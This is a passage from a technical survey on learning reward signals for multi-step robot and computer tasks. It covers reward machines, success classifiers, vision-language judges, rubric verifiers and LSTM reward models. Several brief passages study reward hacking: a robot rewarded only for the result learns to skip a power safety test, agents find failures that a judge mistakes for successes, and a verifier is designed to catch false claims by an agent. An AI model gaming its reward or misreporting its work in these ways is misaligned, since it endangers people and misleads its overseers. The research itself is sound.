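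In one test with several noisy detectors, the learned machine beat the correct handwritten one. False detections gradually raised the handwritten machine's estimated probability that the task was finished, which could end attempts too early. The learned machine's structure slowed this increase. An order that is right when the labels are perfect may therefore not be the best one to use with noisy labels.

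When Parac and colleagues replaced the simulated noise with trained classifiers, neither machine reached optimal performance. This may be partly because Prob-IRM uses independent updating, and a classifier that is wrong about a place is likely to be wrong each time the agent returns.

### Learning from preferences and approvals

The methods above need a reward or a judgement of success, but REMAP, the algorithm in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023), uses comparisons. It presents two sequences of events to a teacher, who says which is better or that they are equal. It treats the score of each sequence as an unknown. A preference adds an inequality between two unknowns, and a tie merges them. Once the answers determine a possible set of nodes and transitions, a constraint solver finds values for the scores.

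REMAP then proposes this machine to the teacher, who either accepts it or gives a sequence that the machine scores wrongly, along with the correct score. If the teacher can always do this, REMAP finds the smallest correct machine in polynomially many queries. But a person who can check a machine against every possible sequence could probably have written the machine themselves. Hsiung and colleagues therefore offer a version that checks the machine on sampled sequences and, with high probability, finds an approximately correct one.

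Both versions assume that the possible events and scores are known and that the teacher ranks consistently. A flying judge may not rank consistently, since two routines that seem equal one day may not seem equal the next. The judge would also be comparing lists such as "roll, loop" and "loop, roll", so something must already have divided the flying into manoeuvres.

*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) combines demonstrations with yes-or-no approvals. It describes tasks in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "eventually" and "not until". A program assigns a probability to each candidate formula and updates it after every demonstration. The update favours stricter formulas among those the demonstration satisfies, doubling a formula's odds for each extra condition.

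Two formulas could describe a flying display. The strict one requires a roll and a loop, with the loop flown only after the roll is done. The loose one requires both in either order. If the formulas start equally likely, five demonstrations with the roll first make the strict one $2^5=32$ times as likely as the loose one. This is reasonable if the order matters, but if the pilot just has a habit of rolling first, the program has learned a rule that isn't part of the task.

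The approvals are meant to correct this. The program chooses an attempt whose acceptability is most uncertain, the robot performs it, and the teacher approves or rejects it. Approving a display with the loop first almost rules out the strict formula, no matter how many demonstrations supported it. In a user study with a robot setting a dinner table, the learned specifications had an average similarity of 0.86 to the intended ones (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.92).

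Shah and colleagues assume that the teacher's approvals are always right and that a known labelling function supplies the propositions. In their dinner-table example, the state records whether each object is "correctly placed". Someone has therefore already worked out how to recognise a correctly placed fork, and the program has to learn only which objects should be on the table and in what order.

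### Inferring the machine from an expert's behaviour

Another option is to infer the machine from an expert's behaviour. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, reason that if an expert acts differently in the same state after two different histories, those histories must have led to different nodes. For instance, a pilot in level flight who has done nothing yet starts a roll, while one who has just rolled starts a loop, so the machine must have one node for "not yet rolled" and another for "rolled". The method gives many such pairs of histories to a solver, which searches for a machine where the two histories in each pair lead to different nodes.

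This method needs the true labels, a model of the environment, an upper limit on the number of nodes and the probability that an optimal expert chooses each action. It does not need rewards, preferences or approvals. It can recover a machine only up to differences that never affect the expert's behaviour.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, removes the need for labels by having the solver compute the labelling function along with the transitions. The researchers tested the method on a robot patrolling four rooms in a fixed order on a grid of 16 cells. It used the expert's behaviour after histories of up to nine steps to recover the order of the rooms and which cells belonged to each one. It couldn't recover the rooms' names, so a person has to look at which cells each learned event covers to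 know what the event means.

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. At nine steps, this small grid produced about 414 million pairs of histories that the machine had to distinguish, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. Selecting only the most informative pairs reduced the number to 292,000, even with histories of 13 steps. In the better of two settings, this method found the right answer in 96.6% of 30 trials.

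Shehab and colleagues describe their work as a foundational step and not yet a complete practical method. The method assumes a finite set of states, but a camera could produce a practically unlimited number of images of a shirt. It also needs an expert who can perform the task, and a person who can recognise a good aerobatic routine may be unable to fly one.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

All of these approaches except the last start from a vocabulary of events and some way to detect them, which is a serious limitation when the subtasks are ambiguous. A judge who never states the rule could still teach REMAP that the roll must come before the loop, but only if something else can already detect when each manoeuvre has ended.

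A program can learn the detectors too. Someone who can't define a flat shirt can still label a thousand pictures as "flat enough" or "not flat enough", and an engineer can train a classifier on those labels. A pretrained model might make this labelling unnecessary. Li and colleagues tried GPT-4o as a detector in the traffic-light environment and found it nearly as effective as one trained on true labels. But they only asked it to name the colour of a cell in a simple drawing, which is much easier than judging whether a shirt is flat enough to fold.

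Writing the order down makes some errors by the learned detectors harmless. If the machine for the aeroplane is a simple chain, a false report that the screw is tight has no effect while the robot is still placing the wing, because the machine ignores that event until it reaches the screw subtask. But if the detector for the current subtask fires too early, the machine moves on, and a simple chain cannot go back. The engineer can add transitions back to earlier subtasks, which a dropped screw would require anyway, but the machine then also needs a detector for steps that have come undone.

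## Judging only the finished result

People flatten a shirt so that they can fold it well, so a person who looks only at the folded shirt also tests whether it was flat enough. People only have to say whether the result is right, which for a shirt takes a glance. They don't have to label pictures as "flat enough", write down the order of the steps or repair a detector that fires too early.

Judging only the finished result also leaves the agent free to find its own method. A robot might learn to hold a crumpled shirt by the shoulders, shake it out and fold it in the air. A reward machine that gives reward only after the event "shirt flattened on the table" would give this robot none, even though the shirt is just as well folded.

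Hand-written formal checks for computer tasks can easily reject good work. In *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two people reviewed attempts that scripts in the OSWorld-Verified benchmark had marked as failures. One reviewer judged that 37 had succeeded and the other judged that 35 had, with 34 attempts on both lists. One agent had typed commands instead of using the graphical interface. Another had added a spreadsheet column at position D, but the script checked only column C.

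### Training a classifier on pictures of success

A success classifier is a model trained to predict whether an observation or video shows the task completed. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, used such classifiers to reward a real robot arm. The tasks were pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box without wrinkles and sliding a book into a gap on a shelf. The robot's only input was small colour images from a camera.

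Their method starts with 80 pictures of the finished task. The person can arrange the scene by hand and photograph it, without having to demonstrate how to do the task.

The classifier is a neural network that takes one picture, $s$, and estimates the probability $p(y=1\mid s)$ that it shows success. It also needs pictures of failure, which the method takes from the robot's own practice. In the full version, the network computes a score $f(s)$, and training fits

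$$D(s,a)=\frac{e^{f(s)}}{e^{f(s)}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Here $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the current policy chooses action $a$ in that picture, and $D$ estimates the probability that the picture came from the person's examples rather than from practice. Some practice pictures will show real successes, which the method wrongly counts as failures. In theory these errors do no lasting harm, because $f(s)$ approaches the log-probability of success as training converges.

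That log-probability is the robot's reward:

$$r(s)=\log p(y=1\mid s)$$

A picture with a 1% chance of showing success earns a reward of −4.6, one with a 10% chance earns −2.3, and one with a 99% chance earns −0.01. Raising the probability from 1% to 10% adds as much reward as raising it from 10% to 100%, so the robot can get useful guidance well before its first success. To stop the reward from jumping, the researchers also trained the classifier on blends of two pictures, with the labels blended in the same proportion.

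During training, the robot asks for help at fixed intervals. It shows the person the picture taken since the last question that the classifier rates most likely to show success, and the person answers yes or no. Singh and colleagues found that this worked better than asking about the picture the classifier was most uncertain about. A robot that seeks high scores will find the failures that the classifier mistakes for successes, and those are the mistakes a person most needs to correct. If the person answers yes, the picture is added to the examples of success; otherwise it stays labelled as a failure, as all pictures from practice are by default.

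| Task | Practice | Questions | Full method | Questions only | Practice pictures only | Plain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug onto coaster | 1.5 hours | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloth over box | 4 hours | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Book onto shelf | 3 hours | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The last four columns give success rates after training. The plain classifier learned from a fixed set of pictures, with no answers from a person and no new failures from practice. Each rate comes from only ten trials, and a robot with a true success rate of 74% would succeed ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Still, the gap between 100% and 0% on all three tasks is too large to be luck. The person answered questions about at most 0.4% of the time steps.

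The book task also shows an advantage over giving the robot a single picture to imitate, because the shelf had several gaps and the robot learned to use whichever was nearest. But these results are now dated. Each task required new pictures and a new classifier, and each was a single short manipulation with its result in plain view.

Two years later, Mohtasib, Ghalamzan and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Task Success Classifiers for Robotic Manipulation from Few Real Demonstrations*, reduced the supervision to five demonstrations per task. A person moved the robot's arms through the task and touched a sensor on its head when the task was complete. That one touch labelled the whole recording, with every image before it marked unfinished and every image after it finished. Their best classifier also learned to predict how much of the demonstration had elapsed and to ignore differences between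 the training and test scenes. It averaged 97.3% accuracy on five kitchen tasks and 95.5% on ten tasks from another dataset, compared with 82.4% and 90.3% for a network without these additions.

The second pair of figures is less impressive than it looks, because about 86% of the test images in that dataset show unfinished tasks. A classifier that always answered "not finished" would be right that often. The best classifier missed about a fifth of the finished images. Mohtasib and colleagues measured only its accuracy and did not train a robot with it.

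### Asking a pretrained model

A vision-language model can already answer questions about pictures, so an engineer can describe the task in words instead of training a classifier for it. An early version of this approach was Success VQA (Du et al., 2023), which *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) describes as turning robot outcomes into questions about images.

RoboJev is itself a recent judge of this kind. It receives the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and the last frame from any other camera. Instead of asking for a written answer, the program compares the model's scores for the words "true" and "false" as the next word, $z_1$ and $z_0$. Leaving out two tiny corrections, the probability of success is

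$$p=\frac{e^{z_1/T}}{e^{z_0/T}+e^{z_1/T}}$$

The constant $T$, which Chen set to 0.9 using a separate set of recordings, controls how extreme the probabilities are.

The same kind of model can estimate progress if the prompt asks for it. *OSCAR* (2026), which presents a model that generates videos of robots at work, uses GPT-5 to score those videos. GPT-5 receives the instruction and 32 frames, and returns a yes-or-no verdict, a progress score from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason. Its verdict matched the human label on 78 of 100 real videos, accepting 33 of the 50 successes and rejecting 45 of the 50 failures. These figures measure only the verdict, and a model that usually recognises a finished task could still give poor progress scores halfway through.

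A larger comparison, *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), found weaker results. It tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources, using labels from the people and simulators behind the original recordings. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognises, so guessing scores 50%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77%. No model scored above 60% on a set of assembly tasks where parts had to fit together precisely.

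Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B-it, another of the better models, to find out what went wrong, though they followed no fixed procedure. The model often identified what was in doubt but still answered "success". In one case it counted a bolt as inserted after the robot had carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. The reasoning was longer on average for wrong answers than for right ones, so more thinking may not help. Not all models are too lenient, since GPT-5 rejected a third of the real successes in *OSCAR*.

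Training a judge specifically on robot failures helps mainly with familiar robots and scenes. *Guardian* (2025) reports that its specialised model recognised 91% of successful executions and 76% of failures in its own test sets. Its lowest detection rate, 61%, was for failures in which the robot moved the right object but left it in the wrong final position or condition. In FailBench, the same model averaged 63%, slightly less than the general model it was built from. All five specialised judges in that comparison scored below their starting models.

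Chen found a similar pattern. Specialised training raised balanced accuracy from 88.1% to 95.2% on a familiar type of robot, but on unfamiliar laboratories and robots the trained judge scored 78.2% and the original model 79.4%.

FailBench didn't include the newest models, which may be better. The best score it reported on recordings from ArmnetBench, a collection of attempts by low-cost robot arms, was 78%. In Chen's test on the same collection, GPT-6 Astra scored 93.3% with only four frames per attempt, but the two tests used different selections of attempts. On the unfamiliar laboratories and robots, GPT-6 Astra scored 77.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.9%. It is therefore unclear whether newer models can reliably judge attempts by unfamiliar robots.

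Some videos don't show whether the robot succeeded. Chen asked one person to label 200 videos that robot owners had shared publicly, and the person couldn't tell in 65 of them. The leading models were right on 93% or 94% of the other 135, but those figures exclude the 65 videos that were hardest to judge.

### Rubrics for work on a computer

For office work, the question "did the agent succeed?" can include many smaller ones. A rubric splits it into written criteria, each worth points. A person or a language model writes the criteria, a separate model call checks the result against them, and the total can serve as a reward.

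*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example, the Universal Verifier, which was built for tasks on the web. A language model first writes the rubric from the task description alone, because when one call both wrote and scored the rubric, the model tended to tailor the criteria to what the agent had done. The system then rates each screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the most relevant ones. It scores the criteria twice, once from the record of actions and again with the screenshots, because a difference between the two scores can expose a false claim by the agent.

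The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

$$r_{\text{proc}}=\frac{\sum_{i\in A}\text{points earned}_i}{\sum_{i\in A}\text{points available}_i}$$

The set $A$ contains only the criteria that apply. Suppose someone asks for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones. The rubric might give 2 points for searching, 3 for putting the right berries in the basket and 2 for paying. It would list organic and ordinary berries as separate criteria, and $A$ would include only the one that applies. If the agent does everything correctly until a login page blocks the payment, it earns all 7 points. A separate yes-or-no outcome score would be "no", because the user still has no blueberries.

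A badly written rubric can be worse than none. Rosset and colleagues found that when language models wrote rubrics, they often invented requirements that nobody had asked for. Some rubrics also penalised the agent several times for a single early mistake, because the agent then failed every criterion that depended on that step.

The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the verifier agreed with people. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. On 140 attempts labelled by the researchers' own experts, the outcome score had a kappa of 0.64, accepting 1% of failures and rejecting 32% of successes. These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers had tuned the verifier on the same attempts. On 106 attempts labelled by outside annotators, kappa was 0.58, and the verifier accepted 8% of failures and rejected 31% of successes.

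Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, since kappa between the outside annotators was 0.53 to 0.57. But the annotators' kappa with the verifier was only 0.39 when they judged without seeing its reasoning, and rose to 0.63 once they had seen it. In most cases where annotators changed their minds, the verifier had pointed out a failure they had missed. Even so, agreement is weaker evidence when annotators have read the verifier's reasoning than when they judge independently.

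More specific questions may be easier to judge. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a vision-language model checked 518 intermediate checkpoints in 100 office tasks and agreed with two human annotators with a kappa of 0.87. Programs don't necessarily judge better than such models, even though they always give the same answer to the same input. In *SCALECUA* (2026), automatically generated programs for checking computer tasks agreed with expert reviewers on 82.5% of 160 attempts.

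Successes are rare when an agent starts learning, so false alarms matter more, as they did for the coffee machine detector. The table applies several judges' reported rates to 1,000 attempts, of which 100 succeed. WebVoyager is an older judge, shown here with GPT-4o.

| Judge | Successes accepted (of 100) | Failures accepted (of 900) | Share of accepted attempts that really succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
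| GPT-5 on robot videos | 66 | 90 | 42% |
| Judge trained on robot failures | 91 | 216 | 30% |
| WebVoyager on web tasks | 76 | 405 | 16% |
| Universal Verifier, developers' labels | 68 | 9 | 88% |
| Universal Verifier, outside labels | 69 | 72 | 49% |

These judges worked on different tasks, so they can't be ranked from the table. But when successes are this rare, a judge that accepts fewer failures is usually better, even if it misses some successes.

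### When the last picture is enough

The last picture is enough to judge an attempt when any two attempts that end in the same picture deserve the same verdict. If they don't, the picture lacks the evidence to tell them apart, and no model can avoid some mistakes, as with the reward without memory that was used to score the roll and the loop.

A folded shirt comes close to meeting this condition. A neat shirt in the corner of the table is a good result however the robot folded it, though a pleat might be hidden inside the fold. A model may still misinterpret the visible evidence, and Chen lists folding among the tasks that are still difficult to judge.

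A dive does not meet the condition at all. At the end, the diver is under water, and the pool looks the same after two somersaults as after three. The splash is evidence only about the entry, not about what happened in the air. Unlike flattening a shirt, the somersaults are themselves what the judges want to see, so nobody can assess them through a later result. Aerobatic displays have the same problem.

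A skipped safety check is more dangerous because the result can look perfect. Suppose a robot that replaces electrical sockets should first test that the power is off. The new socket works equally well whether or not the robot tested, unless the power happened to be on. A reward based only on the socket can even teach the robot to skip the test. If the job takes 50 time steps, 10 of them for the test, and the discount factor is 0.99, a reward of 1 for the finished socket is worth $0.99^{50}\approx0.61$ with the test and $0.99^{40}\approx0.67$, about 11% more, without it.

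With a hidden screw, the evidence still exists at the end, but the camera can't capture it. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) studied something similar in a simulation of a robot inserting a peg into a socket. The robot's own check, which used only its joint movements, reported success in 500 attempts, but 159 of them were failures. A detector trained on joint speeds caught 65% of the false successes in a held-out test, while one trained on the final image caught 94%.

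That result supports judging from the final image only because the failed pegs ended up visibly away from the socket. A screw that has stripped its hole looks the same as a tight one. The robot could pull on the part while the judge checks whether it moves, which would show whether the screw is holding but add a step.

### Watching the whole attempt

For the dive and the safety check, the obvious remedy is to show the judge the whole video. Chen found that seeing earlier frames helps even on ordinary robot tasks. On unfamiliar robots, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 77.6% of the time with only the final frame from each camera, and 89.0% of the time with ten frames. In computer tasks, the screen that shows a step was completed may also disappear before the end. *WindowsWorld* reports that its judge sometimes missed a completed step because the agent had since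 minimised or switched the window.

This is why Rosset and colleagues search every screenshot. They also separately check for side effects, such as buying a warranty that nobody requested, and count a skipped required step as a mistake, which lowers the process score. Counting skipped steps would catch the missing power test if the rubric included it.

Short videos cost little to judge. Chen estimates that 1,000 verdicts, each based on ten frames, cost about $0.19 in rented computing time, excluding video preparation. Long tasks are harder because ten frames can miss a lot. A robot may have five minutes to fold a shirt. If the judge receives 32 evenly spaced frames, they are almost ten seconds apart, and an event that lasts two seconds has about a 21% chance of appearing in one of them. With ten frames, the chance is 6%. To be sure of catching the event, the judge would need a frame every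 two seconds, or about 151 in total. A dive lasts only a few seconds, so 32 frames cover it closely.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, describe a more careful and more expensive judge for computer-generated videos of robots. It first describes 32 frames without access to the instruction, which makes it less likely to report what should have happened instead of what did. It then turns the instruction into a fixed list of required actions, objects, order and results, and looks again at frames where the verdict is in doubt. The reward combines fixed scores for the task ($T$), physical plausibility ($P$) and image quality ($V$):

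$$R=(0.7T+0.2P+0.1V)(0.5+0.5P)$$

By this formula, a clear and physically plausible video of a complete failure ($T=0$, $P=V=1$) would still earn 0.3. A further rule therefore sets the reward to zero if the task has failed or if the video doesn't show something essential. This rule penalises good work that the camera misses, such as a screw tightened out of sight, but it is safer than assuming success.

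The list of required actions also brings back some of the structure that judging only the result was supposed to avoid. A language model can write the list, which may leave people less to do, but someone still has to notice if the power test is missing or if the list requires flattening when the robot can fold in the air.

Even a judge that watches everything gives the agent little to learn from if it returns only one yes-or-no verdict. An agent that completes each of the model aeroplane's nine subtasks half the time, independently, will finish the whole aeroplane in one attempt out of 512 on average. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, describe the same difficulty for software agents that learn by comparing several attempts at one task. A common training method subtracts the attempts' average reward from each attempt's reward. If every attempt fails, all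 the differences are zero, and the agent learns nothing, even from an attempt that almost worked.

Their remedy keeps the pass-or-fail test but has the agent's own language model compare the failed attempts with each other, using a rubric about how well each one searched for and investigated the fault. In the main experiments, the comparisons could raise or lower a failed attempt's reward by at most 0.15, so it could never earn more than a successful one. The share of problems solved rose from 32.1% to 34.7% in one setting and rose slightly in the others. The comparisons require more computing, since eight failed attempts can form up to 28 pairs. The model also receives a correct solution for reference, which is available in a dataset of software faults but usually not for a household request.

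## Inferring subtask status from scores for whole trajectories

A score for a whole attempt gives an agent more to learn from than a pass-or-fail verdict. If one gymnastic routine scores 11 and another scores 13, the second probably contains something the judge values. With enough scored routines, a program can estimate which moments affected the scores. Early and colleagues built reward models that do this even when the value of a moment depends on earlier ones. The models learn from recorded attempts and one score for each, so nobody has to list the subtasks, write down their order or train a detector for completed rolls.

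### Labels on bags

The approach comes from multiple instance learning, a kind of machine learning for data in which each label describes a group of items (a bag) instead of a single item (an instance). For example, if supermarket receipts listed the products but gave only the total price, each basket would be a bag, its total would be the label, and each product would be an instance. A single total of £7 is little help in working out the price of milk, but if baskets with milk tend to cost £1 more than similar baskets without it, a program can infer the price. A few hundred receipts may be enough to price everything in the shop.

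Early and colleagues noticed that learning a reward from scores has the same form as multiple-instance learning. A trajectory is a bag, each state-action pair is an instance, the return is the bag's label, and the rewards are the unknown labels of the instances.

The simplest methods assume that instances contribute independently and that their order doesn't matter. This works for a shop with fixed prices, but suppose some customers scan a voucher at the till and pay half price for everything they scan afterwards. A pint of milk then costs £1 if scanned before the voucher and 50p if scanned after it, so no single price fits all the totals. The program has to learn that the voucher changes the price of later items, as well as learning the prices themselves. Similarly, when the judge wants a roll before a loop, the value of the loop depends on whether the roll has already been completed.

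### What training adjusts

The data consist of $N$ trajectories, each with a score $G(\xi_i)$. Training looks for a reward function, an update function and a starting hidden state that together make the predicted returns as close as possible to the scores:

$$\min_{R',\,\delta',\,h'_0}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(G(\xi_i)-\hat G_i\big)^2$$

Primes distinguish learned versions from true ones. The predicted return $\hat G_i$ is the sum of the learned rewards $R'$ over all steps of trajectory $i$, with a hidden state that starts at $h'_0$ and changes at each step according to $\delta'$.

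The error depends only on the total of the predicted rewards. Suppose the model predicts 40 for an attempt that scored 60. The squared error is 400, and its derivative with respect to the reward at any step is $-2(60-40)=-40$. Training therefore pushes up the reward of every step in the attempt equally, including the useless ones. The model can still learn which steps matter because the same network computes the rewards for all steps in all attempts. Over many attempts, the pushes up and down roughly cancel for steps that are as common in bad attempts as in good ones, and add up for steps that occur mainly in good ones.

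### Four reward models

Early and colleagues compared four neural networks. Each starts with a feature extractor, which converts the observation at each time step into a list of numbers, and ends with a head network, which makes a prediction. Three of them have a long short-term memory network (LSTM) in between. An LSTM reads a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a memory, which is also a list of numbers. Learned gates control how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add. The memory serves as the hidden state $h'$, and the gates serve as $\delta'$. The researchers preferred an LSTM to a transformer, which has no direct equivalent of a state carried forward in time.

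| Model | Input to the head | Output of the head | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Features of the current step | Reward for the step | Sum of the rewards |
| Embedding-space LSTM | Hidden state after the last step | Return | The output itself |
| Instance-space LSTM | Hidden state at each step | Reward for the step | Sum of the rewards |
| Skip-connection LSTM | Hidden state and features at each step | Reward for the step | Sum of the rewards |

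The model with no memory is the usual Markovian reward model. The embedding-space LSTM is an existing design that predicts the return without predicting any rewards. To get rewards from it, the researchers feed the hidden state after each step into the head, as if the attempt had ended there. The result is a partial return, $g'_t$, and the reward is the change since the previous step:

$$r'_t=g'_t-g'_{t-1},\qquad g'_0=0$$

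These rewards always add up to the predicted return, because the intermediate terms cancel, but they can still be badly wrong. If the partial returns after each of four steps are 7, −4, 9 and 3, the rewards are 7, −11, 13 and −6, which add up to 3, and that may be the right score. Training compares only the last partial return with a score, so if every attempt lasts 100 steps, nothing corrects the head's output at step 40.

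Taking differences can be valid. *Align-RUDDER* (2020) also uses differences between successive predictions when it takes a reward that arrives only at the end of an attempt and spreads it over the earlier steps. Its theory shows that this spread is optimal if the expected reward at each step equals the change in the expected return. The differences are therefore useful when the prediction at every step is accurate, but there is no particular reason to expect that accuracy from the embedding-space LSTM.

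The instance-space LSTM treats the head's output at each step as the reward and sums these outputs to predict the return. Training therefore backpropagates the error in the predicted return through the rewards. A misplaced reward of 13 changes the predicted return of every attempt that contains a similar step, so training can reduce that reward.

The fourth model adds a skip connection, which passes the features of the current step directly to the head. In the smaller tasks, the hidden state is only two numbers long. Without the skip connection, the head receives only those two numbers, so they have to record both what happened earlier and where the agent is now. The skip connection adds 32 features of the current step to the head's input, so the hidden state only needs to record the history.

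### The Key task on a short trajectory

In the Key task, an agent moves around a square with sides one unit long. Each action moves it 0.1 up, down, left or right, or leaves it in place, with a little random noise. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every time step it spends in a treasure zone near the top, but only if it has first collected a key by entering a zone near the bottom. The agent observes only its position, so whether it has the key is a hidden state, $h$, which starts at 0 and switches to 1 when the agent enters the key zone.

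Ignoring the noise, suppose the agent starts just below the treasure, enters it too early, goes down for the key and comes back:

| Time steps | Height | Place | $h$ after the update | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | Open ground | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.7 | Treasure zone | 0 | 0 |
| 2–4 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | Open ground | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.3 | Key zone | 1 | 0 |
| 6–8 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | Open ground | 1 | 0 |
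| 9–11 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 | Treasure zone | 1 | 1 |

The return is 3. The agent is in the same place at steps 1 and 9, but earns 0 the first time and 1 the second.

This score alone is not evidence of a key, because the agent spent four steps in the treasure zone and a reward of 0.75 for each would explain a score of 3. In another attempt, the agent fetched the key first, then spent four steps in the treasure zone and scored 4. In a third, it spent four steps there without ever fetching the key and scored 0. All three attempts included four steps in the treasure zone, so no single reward per step there can explain their different scores.

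A model with no memory can get closer by rewarding the key zone instead. Suppose it gives $r$ for each step in the treasure zone, $k$ for each step in the key zone and nothing elsewhere. If both attempts with a key include one step in the key zone, the model predicts $4r+k$ for each of them and $4r$ for the attempt without a key. The best fit is $r=0$ and $k=3.5$, with a mean squared error of about 0.17. Despite this low error, an agent that optimised this reward would walk to the key zone and stay there, earning 3.5 at every step and never visiting the treasure. A model with one bit of memory can predict all three scores exactly by giving a reward of 1 for each step in the treasure zone while $h=1$.

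### Passing the hidden state to the agent

As with the roll and the loop, the agent needs the hidden state as well as the reward. Halfway between the two zones, it should go up if it has the key and down if it doesn't, but its position is the same in both cases. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) proposes a way for an agent to learn what to add to its state from records of which attempts earned a reward.

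Early and colleagues give this information to the agent, since their reward model already computes it. A program between the agent and the environment resets the hidden state to $h'_0$ at the start of each attempt. At every step, the LSTM updates the hidden state, and the program appends the new hidden state to the state the agent observes and uses it to compute the reward. In the Key task, the agent therefore receives four numbers instead of two. Its learning algorithm needs no changes, and the reward model no longer has to predict a return.

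This arrangement is risky because the agent and the reward depend on the same estimate. If the hidden state wrongly indicates that the agent has the key, the agent receives a reward it hasn't earned and an observation that makes the reward look deserved.

### The other tasks and the data

Three of the remaining tasks take place in the same square and last 100 time steps. In Timer, each step in the treasure zone gives a reward of −1 during the first 50 time steps and +1 afterwards. In Moving, the treasure zone slides from side to side. In Charger, a charging zone replaces the key zone. Each step there adds 0.02 to the agent's charge, up to a maximum of 1, and each step in the treasure zone gives a reward equal to the current charge.

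Charger is the closest of the four to a subtask with partial progress, because the agent has to judge when it has charged for long enough. If it spends six steps travelling and $n$ steps charging, it has $94-n$ steps left for the treasure and earns $0.02n(94-n)$. The maximum is about 44.2, at $n=47$, which is also the return of the best example trajectory that Early and colleagues constructed by hand.

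The fifth task adapts Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a spacecraft has to land gently. In this version, the lander must spend 50 steps on the landing pad, then take off and hover in a zone above the pad. An attempt can last 500 steps, and the state does not record how long the lander has spent on the pad.

Key, Charger and Lunar Lander resemble tasks with ambiguous subtasks in that what the agent should do next depends on what it has already done. In Timer and Moving, the hidden state depends only on elapsed time. But in all five tasks, the completion conditions are unambiguous rectangles, counts or simple formulas that the models only had to recover.

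For each task in the square, Early and colleagues generated random movements until they had 5,000 trajectories with a good mix of outcomes. The Key data contained 1,250 attempts without the key, 1,250 with the key but no treasure afterwards, and 2,500 that reached the treasure with the key. Random control would almost never produce a useful Lunar Lander attempt, so they reused 9,762 trajectories from agents they had trained on the true reward. They acknowledge that this may seem to "put the cart before the horse".

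Sorting the attempts into these groups also required the true hidden state. A person could sort them by watching, but 5,000 ten-second videos would take about 14 hours, not counting the ones the person discarded.

### Accuracy of the reward models

The table gives mean squared errors on trajectories that Early and colleagues held out of training. They divided the Lunar Lander returns by 100, and the reward errors for that task are in units of $10^{-5}$.

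| Prediction | Model | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | No memory | 130.8 | 22.24 | 7.764 | 7.783 | 2.297 |
| Return | Embedding-space LSTM | 3.151 | 13.04 | 0.360 | 0.689 | 0.416 |
| Return | Instance-space LSTM | 7.313 | 11.13 | 0.488 | 0.628 | 1.223 |
| Return | Skip-connection LSTM | 0.605 | 5.307 | 0.391 | 0.125 | 0.501 |
| Reward | No memory | 0.217 | 0.068 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 7.484 |
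| Reward | Embedding-space LSTM | 101.8 | 3.033 | 0.010 | 0.037 | 120.2 |
| Reward | Instance-space LSTM | 0.263 | 0.069 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 9.336 |
| Reward | Skip-connection LSTM | 0.073 | 0.026 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 7.365 |

Memory made the predicted returns much more accurate. On the Key task, the error fell from 7.764 without memory to 0.391 with the skip-connection LSTM. The square roots of these errors are about 2.8 and 0.6 steps, since a return in this task is the number of steps the agent spent at the treasure with the key. The embedding-space LSTM had a slightly lower error of 0.360, but the difference between the two LSTMs is smaller than the standard error of either figure.

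The embedding-space LSTM predicted rewards much less accurately than returns. In Timer, it cut the return error from 130.8 to 3.151, but its reward error was 101.8. The true rewards are always −1, 0 or 1, so predicting 0 at every step would give an error of at most 1. Someone who checked the LSTM only against judges' scores would think it was good, but an agent trained on it would learn from rewards that were mostly noise.

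Putting the rewards on the training path reduced Timer's reward error to 0.263, still slightly worse than the 0.217 of the model with no memory. Memory improved the rewards for Timer and Moving only with the skip connection. For Key and Charger, the instance-space LSTM was already several times more accurate than the model with no memory.

The results for Lunar Lander are weaker evidence. The skip-connection LSTM predicted returns much better than the model with no memory, but their reward errors differed by well under the standard errors. The figures cover only the best five of ten training runs for each model, because some runs stopped improving early. The researchers ranked the runs by reward error, which nobody could calculate from judges' scores alone, though a person could still have spotted most of the failed runs because their return errors stayed above about 2.1. The researchers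 also steered the models away from negative predictions because they knew that no true reward in this task is negative.

### Training agents on the learned rewards

To test whether agents could learn from the predicted rewards, Early and colleagues trained agents with each LSTM and measured the agents' performance by the true reward. For comparison, they trained some agents with the true reward and the true hidden state, and others with the true reward alone.

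Agents without the hidden state did poorly, as expected, since they can't tell which subtask they are on. Among the learned models, the skip-connection LSTM produced the best agents. Their performance came closest to that of agents with full access to the ground truth, and exceeded it in Timer and Lunar Lander.

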